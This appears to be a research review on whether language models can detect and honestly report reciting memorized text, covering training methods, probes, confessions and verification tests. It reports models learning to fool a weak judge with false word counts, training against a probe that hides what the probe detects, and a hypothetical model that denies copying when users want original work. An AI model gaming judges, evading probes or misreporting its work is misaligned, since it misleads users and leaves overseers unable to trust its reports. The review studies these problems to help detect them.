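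The choice of passages made a large difference for books but mattered much less for web text, where random passages produced 9.0 points of the 11.8-point drop. Some of the effect must therefore come from something other than memorization, perhaps a preference for the larger model's style. The training also did not distinguish wanted from unwanted recitation, and the model lost almost all of its ability to quote famous works.

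To restore that ability, Chen and colleagues added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The model learned to prefer the paraphrase when the prompt was "Copying: No" and the original when it was "Copying: Yes". They trained the chat model Tülu 3 8B this way and mixed in ordinary preference data to protect its other abilities.

| Tülu 3 8B | Web recitation | Creative writing | Famous quotations |
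|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Told not to copy, no new training | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Trained, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Trained, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

Without the training, an instruction not to copy had little effect on web recitation and almost none on creative writing, but it cut quotation by more than ten points. One plausible reason is that a request for a named poem makes it obvious that the answer would be a copy, while a request for a story gives no such sign.

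Training without the ordinary preference data suppressed recitation the most, reducing web recitation under "Copying: No" to 0.1%. But it also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it answers users, from 32.8 to 5.2. When that data was mixed in, the score was 23.9.

### Control without a report

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can internally distinguish memorized text from paraphrases. It must be using some difference between the two, because it also recited less on passages that were not in the training pairs. But that difference could be how confidently the model predicts the text. When they measured the loss of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 new documents before and after training, the text that had been easiest to predict tended to lose the most probability. A model that had learned to avoid long stretches of near-certain predictions would show the same pattern.

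Such a rule would probably also disrupt text that the model predicts with high confidence but not from memory, as when it counts or copies from a pasted document. Chen and colleagues don't report testing either case. In their results, accuracy on math word problems fell from 58.0% to 53.5% in Llama but rose from 83.5% to 86.5% in Qwen2.5 7B.

This training doesn't require the model to report when it is reciting, even if it does use a signal specific to memory. "Copying: No" is an input, and the loss only compares the probabilities of two texts. The trained model still recited 7.6% of the web passages when told not to, and it might well deny having done so if a user asked.

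Training can also increase recitation. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote Wikipedia more so that readers could easily check their answers. They sampled several answers to each question and scored each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that appear in Wikipedia. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer of a pair, using the same kind of loss as Chen and colleagues. They required the two answers to have similar lengths so that the model couldn't improve its score through length alone.

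The average score of Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. The base model's average score when continuing Wikipedia passages rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The chat model also improved from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a Reddit forum that it had not been trained on. Asking the chat model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia had raised its initial 34.9% score by just 1.3 points.

Before training, the model named LeBron James as the basketball player who had won the most valuable player award most often. Afterwards it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used Wikipedia's phrase "has won the award a record six times". But 25 characters is only four or five words, and the score doesn't distinguish many short matches from one long quotation. The model may partly have learned to write like an encyclopedia. It also didn't learn to put the borrowed words in quotation marks. The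 method is the useful part for a project on self-reports, because a program that searches a text collection supplied the entire training signal.

### Reporting when it learned something

A model has to draw on some trace of its training to report recitation truthfully. *Fresh in memory*, by Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, comes closest to showing that a model can learn to use such a trace.

The researchers took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf". They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes over each. Then they asked the model a kind of question it had not been trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations.

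The average activations for the six groups lined up along one direction in the order of training. A probe could tell the first group from the sixth with over 90% accuracy, even for people whose activations were not in its training data. Neighboring groups were harder to separate. Training again on an earlier group moved its average to the "most recent" end, and extra passes over a group moved its average in the same direction. The signal therefore seems to reflect both how recently and how much the model trained on something.

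For the verbal report, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a model with only two training stages. They fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On aliases left out of the fine-tuning, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The spelling of a random string doesn't reveal when the model was trained on it, so the answers must have depended on a trace left by the earlier training.

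That trace might only reflect confidence, if the model knew the recent names better. To test this for the probes, Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed seven measures of the model's next-token prediction, including how spread out the probabilities were, and trained new probes on examples chosen so that the two stages matched on all seven together. At eight of the last ten token positions, the new probes did about as well as probes trained on an equally small random set of examples. Matching on measures from 20 sampled continuations lowered performance by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence therefore explains some of the signal but not most of it. They didn't apply these controls to the verbal reports, which could have relied more on confidence.

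Developers usually shuffle their training data, and the signal weakened when the groups were mixed. After 30 more passes over all six groups together, the accuracy of newly trained probes on the first and sixth groups fell from over 90% to about 63%. In a version with names such as "prickly cyan mouse" and more varied sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%.

In one experiment, every person appeared in both stages of training, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this signal completely. The model apparently retained much more information about when it was trained on a subject than about when it was trained on an exact piece of text. This is discouraging for detecting recitation, which involves exact text, although a passage that a model can recite may leave a stronger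 trace than these questions did.

### Citing a source from memory

A model's report would be more useful if it could name the source of a passage rather than a training stage. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to do this. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it. They first trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers, then taught it to answer questions about half of them and cite the right identifier.

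On the other half, the model's top citation was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. The model could choose only among existing identifiers. With random eight-digit identifiers, the figure was still 39.8%, so clues in the surnames don't explain most of the success.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of the document, the model couldn't cite documents outside the practiced half. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved the problem. It also worked to have the model answer the question, recite the rest of the document and then give the identifier, which it had learned as the document's ending.

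Citing real documents is harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on web pages, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, each with its title at the end. On questions about the scientific papers, only 2.4% of the model's citations were right. This rose to 32.6% when they added about seven times as much synthetic text, which restated the facts and linked them to the titles in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for its answers to the same questions and zero for its citations, though Huang and colleagues couldn't restrict it to a list of real titles as they did with their own models.

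A test on fictional documents checked whether the model was just guessing titles that sounded right. The model cited the correct title about 40% of the time, even when many other titles were closer in meaning to the answer.

A correct citation shows that the document supports the statement, but not that the model recited it. Huang and colleagues deliberately trained their model to cite sources for facts that it had rephrased. A citation would still make recitation much easier to check, because a reader could compare the answer with one document instead of searching trillions of tokens.

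### Reporting internal states

Training can greatly improve reports of injected concepts, the artificial changes to activations that Lindsey used. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report such injections on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Training raised Qwen2.5 32B's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%. The trained model named the right concept 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms on unaltered inputs.

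Fonseca Rivera and Africa also constructed the injected directions in other ways and found that detection depended on how closely these resembled the directions used in training. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was between 64% and 96% when the cosine similarity between the new and training directions was about 0.7 or higher, and at most 9% when it was below 0.3. The models therefore had not learned to detect anomalies in general. A model trained to report recited speeches might similarly miss recited code.

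The training also cut Gemma's accuracy on math word problems from 82.8% to 13.0% and raised Qwen2.5 32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%.

Models can also learn to explain activations they are given. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a model received a direction from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at explaining those directions, while Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. But the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 on the same task, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals and to extend to closely related models.

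Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained "oracle" models to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In one demonstration, a model was hinting at a secret word, "tree", which it had learned never to say, and the oracle revealed the word from the model's activations. A developer could ask such an oracle whether a model is reciting. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If a model were reciting the Gettysburg Address, the oracle might just recognize Lincoln's words.

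### Confessions

Penalizing a model for copying gives it an incentive to deny copying. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After GPT-5 Thinking has answered a request, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing any reward it got by cheating.

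In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. That is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, unless every answer contained one. In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge that was poor at counting words. In its answers, the model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored its confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

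In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because admitting a failure is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. They also compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but it made the model much more likely to state outright that it had failed when it had behaved badly.

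Recitation is a harder case because neither the model nor a judge can tell by rereading an obscure paragraph whether it came from the training data. By contrast, a model can check a word count by rereading its answer, and a judge can verify an admission once the model points to the sentence. OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realizing it had made a mistake, and unnoticed copying is a mistake of this kind.

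A model that confesses has access to the activations from its original answer. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers.

### A direct experiment

Researchers could combine these methods to train reports of recitation directly:

1. Choose an open model with searchable training data, such as OLMo, and have it answer everyday requests and continue passages from that data.
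2. Search the data for every output. Label a stretch as recited if at least 50 consecutive tokens match, and as composed if a search that also finds near-copies turns up nothing beyond short phrases. Leave out anything in between.
3. In the next turn, ask the model to go through its answer stretch by stretch and give the probability that it recited each one.
4. Train it on the accuracy of these reports, with no reward or penalty for the recitation itself.
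5. Test it on kinds of text that it never practiced on. If it practiced on speeches, licenses and scripture, for example, test it on manuals, recipes and code.

Barmina and colleagues found long recitations in roughly 1% of outputs after everyday prompts and in 9% to 14% after the opening of a training document. Collecting 16,000 recitations, the number of passages Chen and colleagues used, would therefore take about 1.6 million outputs with everyday prompts but only about 115,000 to 180,000 with document openings. The final stage of training should include recitations in the proportion found after everyday prompts, or the model will learn far too high a rate of recitation.

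A suitable penalty for step 4 is the squared error, (p − r)², where p is the reported probability and r is 1 for a recited stretch and 0 for a composed one. Suppose the model can't tell a group of stretches apart, and 30% of them are recited. If it reports 0.3 for every stretch in the group, its average penalty is 0.21. If it always denies reciting, by reporting 0, its average penalty is 0.30. The model therefore gets a lower penalty for reporting its uncertainty accurately than for denying that it is reciting.

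The composed examples should include new speeches in Lincoln's style, memorized passages retold in different words, and statements of rare facts. Otherwise the model could score well by reporting recitation whenever a text is old-fashioned or its subject is familiar.

### A new classifier or an existing signal?

Even if the experiment produced accurate reports, fine-tuning might have done this by teaching the model to classify text. The model would reread its answer, detect phrases typical of licenses or speeches, and report recitation without using any internal sign that it was reciting.

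Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, showed that a model can learn to report an internal value accurately without reading it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to report the activation of a single neuron at a particular token, and its reports on new text closely followed the true values. Then they replaced the neuron's value with another while the model ran. For neurons in late layers, at any token except the last, the reports were unrelated to the new values. The model must have been inferring the original value from something correlated with it, such as the words. For a neuron in an early layer and a token near the question, the reports' correlation with the new values reached 0.86, so the model did not always rely on this shortcut.

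Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by altering the neuron's value during training as well:

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on altered values) + β × (drift from the original model)

The weight w balances the two kinds of error, and the last term limits changes to the model's other predictions. Reports then followed the altered values much better, especially in the middle layers, and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that the model hadn't been trained on.

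Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how heavily they weighed different factors in a decision. In new areas, the reports correlated with the true weights at about 0.74. Singh and colleagues raise a related doubt, that fine-tuning could have improved the models' stored facts about themselves instead of letting them observe the decision. In the same way, a model might learn that it tends to recite licenses and then report recitation whenever it has written one.

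Other results suggest that fine-tuning can help a model access information it already has. The random names in *Fresh in memory* contained no cues that a text classifier could use. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that Gemma transformed injected concepts predictably even before they trained it, and their training seems to have redirected this process toward a report. According to Tang and colleagues, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that fine-tuning moves the reported information to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanism for putting its states into words can use it.

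A model could also succeed by rereading the passage and recognizing it from training, as it might if a user had pasted it in. It would need neither a style classifier nor a trace of how it wrote the words. This would be more valuable than judging style, because an outsider without the training data couldn't do it. But the model would still be recognizing the passage only after writing it, and it could make mistakes when it has closely retold a familiar passage in new words.

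The remedy that Tang and colleagues found is hard to apply to recitation. They knew which neuron the report was supposed to describe, but nobody has identified the state that constitutes reciting. When Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction at one layer of a small model, the model kept reciting. A model trained to report that direction could therefore do so accurately and still be wrong about whether its words were recited. Labels from the intervention would also conflict with labels from a search of the training data. If an experimenter strengthened the supposed signal while the model was composing, the training would reward the report "recited", but the search would find no match.

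## How a self-report about recitation could be checked

A chatbot that says "I am reciting" about one of its paragraphs could be right by luck, or because the paragraph sounds like a famous text. Before trusting such reports, a researcher would have to rule out several explanations like these, in which the model doesn't consult its own processing.

| Test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The reports match a search of the training data | Guessing, or always giving the same answer |
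| The model does better than an outside model that sees only the text | Judging by style or fame |
| The reports change when an experimenter alters the internal signal but not the text | Accuracy that doesn't depend on the signal |
| The model can distinguish passages planted in its training data from near-twins held out of it | Mere familiarity with the subject |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, adds that a model's self-report should stay the same when the question is reworded. It also recommends checking whether the model's stated confidence in a report matches how accurately the report describes the model's internal mechanisms.

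### When recitation is rare

Suppose a corpus search shows that a model recited 5% of 1,000 passages. The model correctly reports reciting 90% of those, but also wrongly reports reciting 10% of the passages it composed.

| | Recited | Composed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "reciting" | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Model says "composing" | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or 32%. In general, if b is the share of passages that are recited, t the share of those that the model catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

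share of alarms that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4.7%. If it stayed at 10% and the recitation rate were roughly 1%, as Barmina and colleagues found with everyday prompts, just 8% of the alarms would be right. The same model would be right in 90% of its alarms on a test set with equal numbers of recited and composed passages, so a result from a balanced test is a poor guide to ordinary use.

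Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. Because 95% of the passages were composed, a model that always denied reciting would score about 95%, while this one scores about 90%. This model's denials were correct in 855 of 860 cases, partly because so few passages were recited.

Some of the 95 apparent false alarms might be correct, because an exact search misses near-copies. If ten of them were near-copies, 55 of the 140 alarms would be correct, or 39%. A researcher should check the apparent false alarms with a looser search before counting them against the model.

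### What the text gives away

A researcher can test whether a model has privileged access by giving the same passages to an outside model of similar ability and to a simple classifier trained on the labels. The classifier is included because crude cues can work surprisingly well, as word counts did on WikiMIA.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) measured how much a model's behavior added to what the text already revealed. On MIMIR, whose two groups come from the same sources, a word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.65. Adding a score for how much of each real continuation the model could reproduce raised the AUC by only 0.009, within the margin of error. A researcher could similarly add self-reports to the text-only prediction and measure the improvement.

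An average like this can hide very clear individual cases. Maricato took 500 documents from Pythia's training data that contained a real email address or telephone number, gave the model the text just before it, and had the model continue that text 32 times. For 83 documents, Pythia 6.9B reproduced the exact address or number and did not produce it after an unrelated opening. The unrelated opening was a control for very common addresses, which a model may write in any context.

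Personal details such as email addresses would be good material for testing self-reports. Someone who sees an unfamiliar address in a chatbot's answer usually can't tell from the text whether the model copied it or made it up, so a model that could tell would have information the reader lacks. To avoid exposing real addresses, researchers could plant addresses of invented people in the training data. They would also need to balance code and prose in the test. Pythia 6.9B leaked personal details about three times as often in code as in prose, so a model could score well by claiming to recite whenever it wrote code.

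### Altering the signal but not the words

A model might beat the outsider and still base its report on something other than the signal it is supposed to describe. The causal test would work as follows:

1. Have the model write an answer, and search the training data to find which stretches it recited.
2. Run the model over the finished answer again. This time, weaken the supposed recitation signal at the tokens of a recited stretch, or strengthen it at the tokens of a composed one.
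3. Ask whether the model recited that stretch, and record the probabilities for the first token of its reply, as Zou and colleagues did.

The words are the same in every run, so only the altered activations can change the reply.

The alteration could make the model more inclined to say yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. When they injected a concept at the first layer and asked whether the model had detected it, its answers appeared correct up to 97% of the time. But the same injections increased its tendency to say yes just as much on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

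Asking the model to choose avoids this problem. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a recitation test, the experimenter could strengthen the recitation signal in one of several composed paragraphs and ask which one the model had recited. But Llama succeeded only when the concept was injected in the early layers, and its accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8 of 32. That could be a problem for a recitation test, because Slonski's probe was least reliable in the earliest layers.

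The experimenter should also try random changes of the same size. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, models did worse than chance at naming the altered position when the changes were random, so the size of a change couldn't explain their success with real concepts. Singh and colleagues recommend cases that separate a state from whatever usually accompanies it. For recitation, these would include a model counting upward, which is confident without reciting, and a model reciting a passage that the experimenter has interrupted with periods, which makes it less confident.

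A less direct test is to find out whether the report and the behavior have a common cause. The researchers behind *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences that the researchers had set at random. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe the preferences:

| Training step | Match between choices and hidden preferences | Match between reports and choices |
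|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Starting from these two versions, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. They then measured how much each newly trained component contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. The correlation between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

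The measurement would be useful when the truth is hard to check, because it doesn't require anyone to read the reports. But every accurate model came from the later version and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so some other effect of longer training could explain the difference. To apply this to recitation, a researcher would compare the components that produce the recited words with those that produce the report about them.

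### Planting passages and holding back their twins

In a controlled exposure experiment, researchers decide which passages go into the training data. If they choose at random, the included passages won't differ systematically from the others in age, style or subject, so an observer who sees only the text can do no better than guess which ones were included.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They planted book passages, made-up biographies and test questions in the training data up to 256 times each, and kept others out as controls. They also removed 7,540 existing documents that matched the planted texts. For some pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, they planted only one. If a model could identify which one it had trained on, it couldn't be relying on the meaning.

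Planted passages were much easier to detect when there were more copies of them. For passages from little-read books, the largest model's loss separated planted from unplanted text with an AUC of 0.54 after one copy, 0.73 after 16 and 0.996 after 64. If each passage were planted only once, the model would have very little recitation to report.

*FictionalQA* is a ready-made dataset that could hold familiarity with a subject constant. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. The dataset also has 7,500 questions about these 1,500 documents. It comes with three ways of dividing the documents:

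- **By event.** The model trains on two-thirds of the events and never encounters the rest.
- **By document.** It trains on most of the documents about every event, but one in each style is held out.
- **By style.** It trains on four styles and the fifth is held out.

Splitting the dataset by document puts some documents about an event in the training set and holds out others about the same event. After enough training, a model should continue many of the training documents word for word, but it should have to compose a continuation when given the opening of a held-out document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models almost never completed held-out documents exactly, however long the training lasted. An experimenter could therefore ask the model whether it was reciting or composing each continuation, and check the answers by searching 1,500 documents instead of trillions of tokens.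 If the model claimed to be reciting in both cases, it would be reporting its familiarity with the event rather than recitation.

The multiple-choice questions are less suitable for this purpose. Training Llama 3.1 8B on two-thirds of the events raised its accuracy on questions about those events from 32% to 45%, and on questions about events left out of training from 31% to 43%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned general patterns in the invented documents. Correct answers about an event are therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on it, while exact reproduction of a document is much better evidence. The researchers also stopped most runs before five passes over the data, to study learning before the models memorized everything, so a study of recitation would need longer training.

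### Three measures, three verdicts

Some self-reports are about what a model could recite, not what it has just written. To check one, a researcher has to choose a measure of memorization, and that choice can affect whether the report is judged accurate.

Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) studied this in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* using canaries, which are artificial strings that researchers plant in training data and test for later. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on 20 strings paired with text requests and 20 paired with screenshots. Each string contained a secret of 16 random-looking characters. They then trained the model further on material that contained none of the strings, repeating each run three times. They compared three measures: the average loss on the first 20 tokens, the average loss on the 13 tokens of the secret, and whether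 the model's most probable output contained the whole string.

| Strings and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, secret | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text strings, then locating items on screens | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% → 88% |
| Text strings, then refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% → 100% |
| Poorly learned image strings, then locating items on screens | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% → 0% |

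A rise in loss suggests that the model is forgetting. In the first row, almost all the damage was on the last token of the secret, which was outside the first 20 tokens. In the second, about 99% of the change was on the ordinary words before the secret, and the model still had the secret fully memorized. In the third, the loss on the first 20 tokens suggested that the model was learning the strings better, but the loss on the whole secret rose and the model never produced a secret.

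Even exact recall depended on the number of attempts. In the first row, the model failed to produce 7 of the 60 strings on its first try, but only 2 when given 16 attempts. For a few strings, then, whether the self-report "I can still recite this" would have been true depends on how many attempts are allowed.

Fan and colleagues picked these three cases from 34 conditions after seeing the results, and two smaller models didn't reproduce all of them. The study shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often. A researcher should therefore choose the measure and the number of attempts before asking the model anything. To check whether the model has just recited something, a researcher can avoid most of this difficulty by comparing its output with the source.

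### When a check goes out of date

Further training can invalidate a check, partly because it changes what the model has memorized. Wei and colleagues planted passages in only the first quarter of one model's training, and by the end the model no longer had them memorized. A list of passages that one version of a model can recite may therefore be wrong for the next version.

The internal signal can also move, as Nabi found for the direction that separates math problems from factual questions. If it does, a developer would need to fit a new probe to newly labeled examples and repeat the causal test with that probe.

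Training a model against a probe creates a different problem, because the model can change what the probe detects without changing what it recites. Rupa and Andy found that such training can even reverse a probe's reading without removing the information. A developer who rewarded a model for low readings could get them even if the model still recited as before. It would be safer to exclude some probes from training and keep searching the outputs for copied text.

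### Models whose training data is secret

People outside a company can run only some of these tests on its models:

| Who | What they can check |
|---|---|
| A reader | Whether a passage that the chatbot says it recited exists elsewhere |
| An author or publisher | Whether an answer copies their own texts, including unpublished markers they have planted |
| A researcher with ordinary access | Whether reports survive rewording, match public text and beat another model's judgments |
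| The developer | Everything above, plus the full training data and the activations |

When a model says it is reciting, outsiders can often confirm this by finding the source. A claim that it is composing is harder to confirm, because a passage that isn't online might still be in the training data.

Outsiders also can't use membership inference to prove that a model trained on a text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can establish the test's false-alarm rate. That would require knowing how the model would behave if it hadn't trained on the text, and outsiders can't train that version of the model. Testing the model on newer texts is a poor substitute because they differ in date. Unpublished drafts are also unreliable because the published version may have influenced other documents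 in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues describe three methods that can give sound evidence: planting random canaries, adding hidden statistical patterns called watermarks to published text, and getting the model to reproduce a long passage. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and later ranks all N possible numbers by how probable the model finds them. If the model never trained on the real number, then

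chance that the real number ranks in the top k ≤ k / N

With a billion possible numbers, a given number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. But the publisher needs the model's probabilities to rank the numbers, and Maricato notes that companies increasingly restrict access to them. A single copy may also leave too little trace to detect.

If the number appeared in a chatbot's answer with web search turned off, the publisher would have strong evidence that the model was reciting at least that part. The publisher could then ask the chatbot where the sentence came from and check its reply. This would work for only a handful of sentences, but it wouldn't require the developer's help.

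A court or regulator might be able to demand the training records but would have to decide whether to trust them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer can forge a training log in which the model appears to have trained without a particular text. Such a log could make a model's truthful "I am reciting" look like a mistake. An auditor would have a stronger check if the developer had deposited a cryptographic fingerprint of the data before training, because removing a document afterwards would change the fingerprint.

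## What honesty requires of claims about originality

A user asks a chatbot for a new poem about a lighthouse. The chatbot returns sixteen lines and adds, "Here's an original poem I wrote for you." Twelve of the lines come word for word from a magazine poem in the model's training data. The claim is false, but whether it is also dishonest depends on what the model could detect and report.

### Four explanations for one false claim

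- The model has no usable sign that it was reciting.
- Its activations differ from those it has when composing, but the difference has no effect on what it says about the poem.
- When the user asks how it wrote the poem, it describes starting with the image of the lamp and later cutting a stanza. It did no such drafting, and the story doesn't draw on anything that happened while it wrote.
- It can tell that it recited the lines, and it says that it composed them.

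Here, a lie is a statement that the speaker can tell is false and makes so that someone will believe it. A model that calls a recited poem original is therefore lying only if it can tell that it is reciting. A failure of candor is broader and includes omitting or embellishing something the speaker could have made clear. If a model could tell that it was reciting but gave the user the poem without saying whether it was original, it would fail in candor without lying.

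A model that calls recited text "original" when it had no usable sign that it was reciting has made an error, but it could still have avoided the word. Similarly, someone who finds a poem in their own handwriting in an old notebook, and can't remember whether they composed it or copied it, would be careless to publish it as theirs.

If a model has an internal signal that it is reciting but can't express it in words, a false claim of originality is also an error, because the model can't withhold what it has no way to report. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case, in which Claude used line lengths in its writing without representing them in a form it could report. But if the developer's engineers had a reliable probe that flagged the twelve lines and still let the product call the poem original, they would be failing to be candid.

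The invented drafting story is a failure of candor if the model can explain in other conversations that it has no record of how it writes, because it could have given that true answer here. The story isn't a lie, since confabulation involves no intent to deceive. But it is probably more harmful than the bare word "original", because a user may take details about a cut stanza as evidence that the model composed the poem.

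Training can also produce denials that don't fit neatly into any of these. Macar and colleagues found that models answer "no" by default when asked about injected thoughts. A model that had learned to deny copying in the same way would deny it whether it had recited a poem or composed one. The denial wouldn't be a lie in the sense above, and the people who trained the model would bear most of the responsibility for it.

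### Evidence that would separate them

One poem can't settle which explanation is right. An experimenter would need to collect many recited and composed poems, label them by searching the training data, and question the model about them under different conditions. The table gives invented results for three models. Each figure is the share of poems that the model classified as recited when asked.

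| Model | Neutral question, recited poems | Neutral question, composed poems | User wants original work, recited poems | User wants original work, composed poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't report the difference | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Reports it consistently | 80% | 10% | 78% | 10% |
| Reports it only when asked neutrally | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The bottom row shows what lying would look like. The model can distinguish the poems when the question is neutral, but its answers stop doing so when the truth would disappoint the user. The pressure might instead have disrupted the model's internal signal, so the experimenter should check that a probe still separates the poems, or ask again in a separately scored confession like OpenAI's. The model in the top row also admits to reciting less often under pressure, but its answers never depended on where the poem came from.

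That top row fits both a model with no signal and one whose signal doesn't affect what it says. A probe that succeeds on new poems, matched for style, would show that the information is in the model, but a failure would show much less because a better probe might succeed.

An experimenter could test for confabulation by putting another model's poem in the chatbot's answer and asking the chatbot how it wrote the poem. If its account is as detailed as those it gives of its own poems, the details probably don't come from the writing. The experimenter should score the account and the verdict separately, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found a model giving a correct verdict with an explanation that was probably wrong.

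Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning included a line such as "these verses are from a published poem, but the user wants something new", it would be strong evidence that a claim of originality was a lie. Written reasoning may leave out much of what affects the answer, so the absence of such a line would be only weak evidence that the model was honest.

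### What to tell the user, and who should do it

On a strict view, a model should call its work original only if it has grounds for saying so, and should otherwise say that it can't tell. People rely on such claims when they submit an essay or publish a song, and they bear the consequences if the claim is wrong. Leaving out the word "original" also loses almost nothing.

If a model said "I can't tell" whenever it was unsure whether a poem was original, it would say so nearly every time, including for the many poems that are new. Long recitations are rare after everyday prompts, so a model has fair grounds for saying that a poem is probably not copied at length. But this is a fact about models in general and only weak evidence about a particular poem. A chatbot with web search could do better by looking up a few distinctive lines and reporting that it found no match, which the user can check.

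Others would make the developer responsible for checking where a model's text came from. The developer has the training data, and searching it works equally well whether the model is mistaken, confabulating or lying. OLMoTrace can do such a search in seconds. Proponents of this view see no reason to rest a user's legal safety on a model's self-knowledge when someone can look the words up.

This is the most practical of the proposals, but it doesn't settle what the model should say. If the search finds nothing and the chatbot calls its poem original, that claim is still stronger than the search supports. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's checks.

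A third group worries about the disclaimers themselves. If every answer carries a warning that it may contain existing text, but only one in a hundred contains a long recitation, then 99 of every 100 warnings are attached to answers with no long recitation. Readers will learn to skip them. The warning also casts doubt on new work and gives the developer an excuse when the work is copied. Warnings based on an unreliable detector would have the same problem to a lesser degree, because most of them could be false alarms.

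That is a good argument against constant warnings, but it doesn't justify volunteering a claim of originality or dodging a direct question. The proposals can also be combined. A chatbot could give the user the poem without comment and, if asked where the poem came from, say what it or the developer has checked. The developer could search for matches and notify the user only when it finds one.

### Filters in current products

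GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, already works roughly this way. In June 2022 GitHub added a setting that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters if they match public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) explains that blocking didn't suit every use, so the company planned to show developers where similar code appeared and under what license.

GitHub Copilot users can now choose whether the tool discards suggestions that match public code or shows them with a reference. According to GitHub, Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. If a user accepts a matching suggestion in the editor, Copilot logs the addresses of the files that contain the code and any license it found. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, so the notices are rare enough to be worth reading. GitHub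 also offers protection against legal claims to customers who use the filter, and later extended that protection to code references.

The check doesn't cover private repositories or code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes the index only every few months. If Copilot shows no notice, it found no match in that index, but this doesn't show that the code is new.

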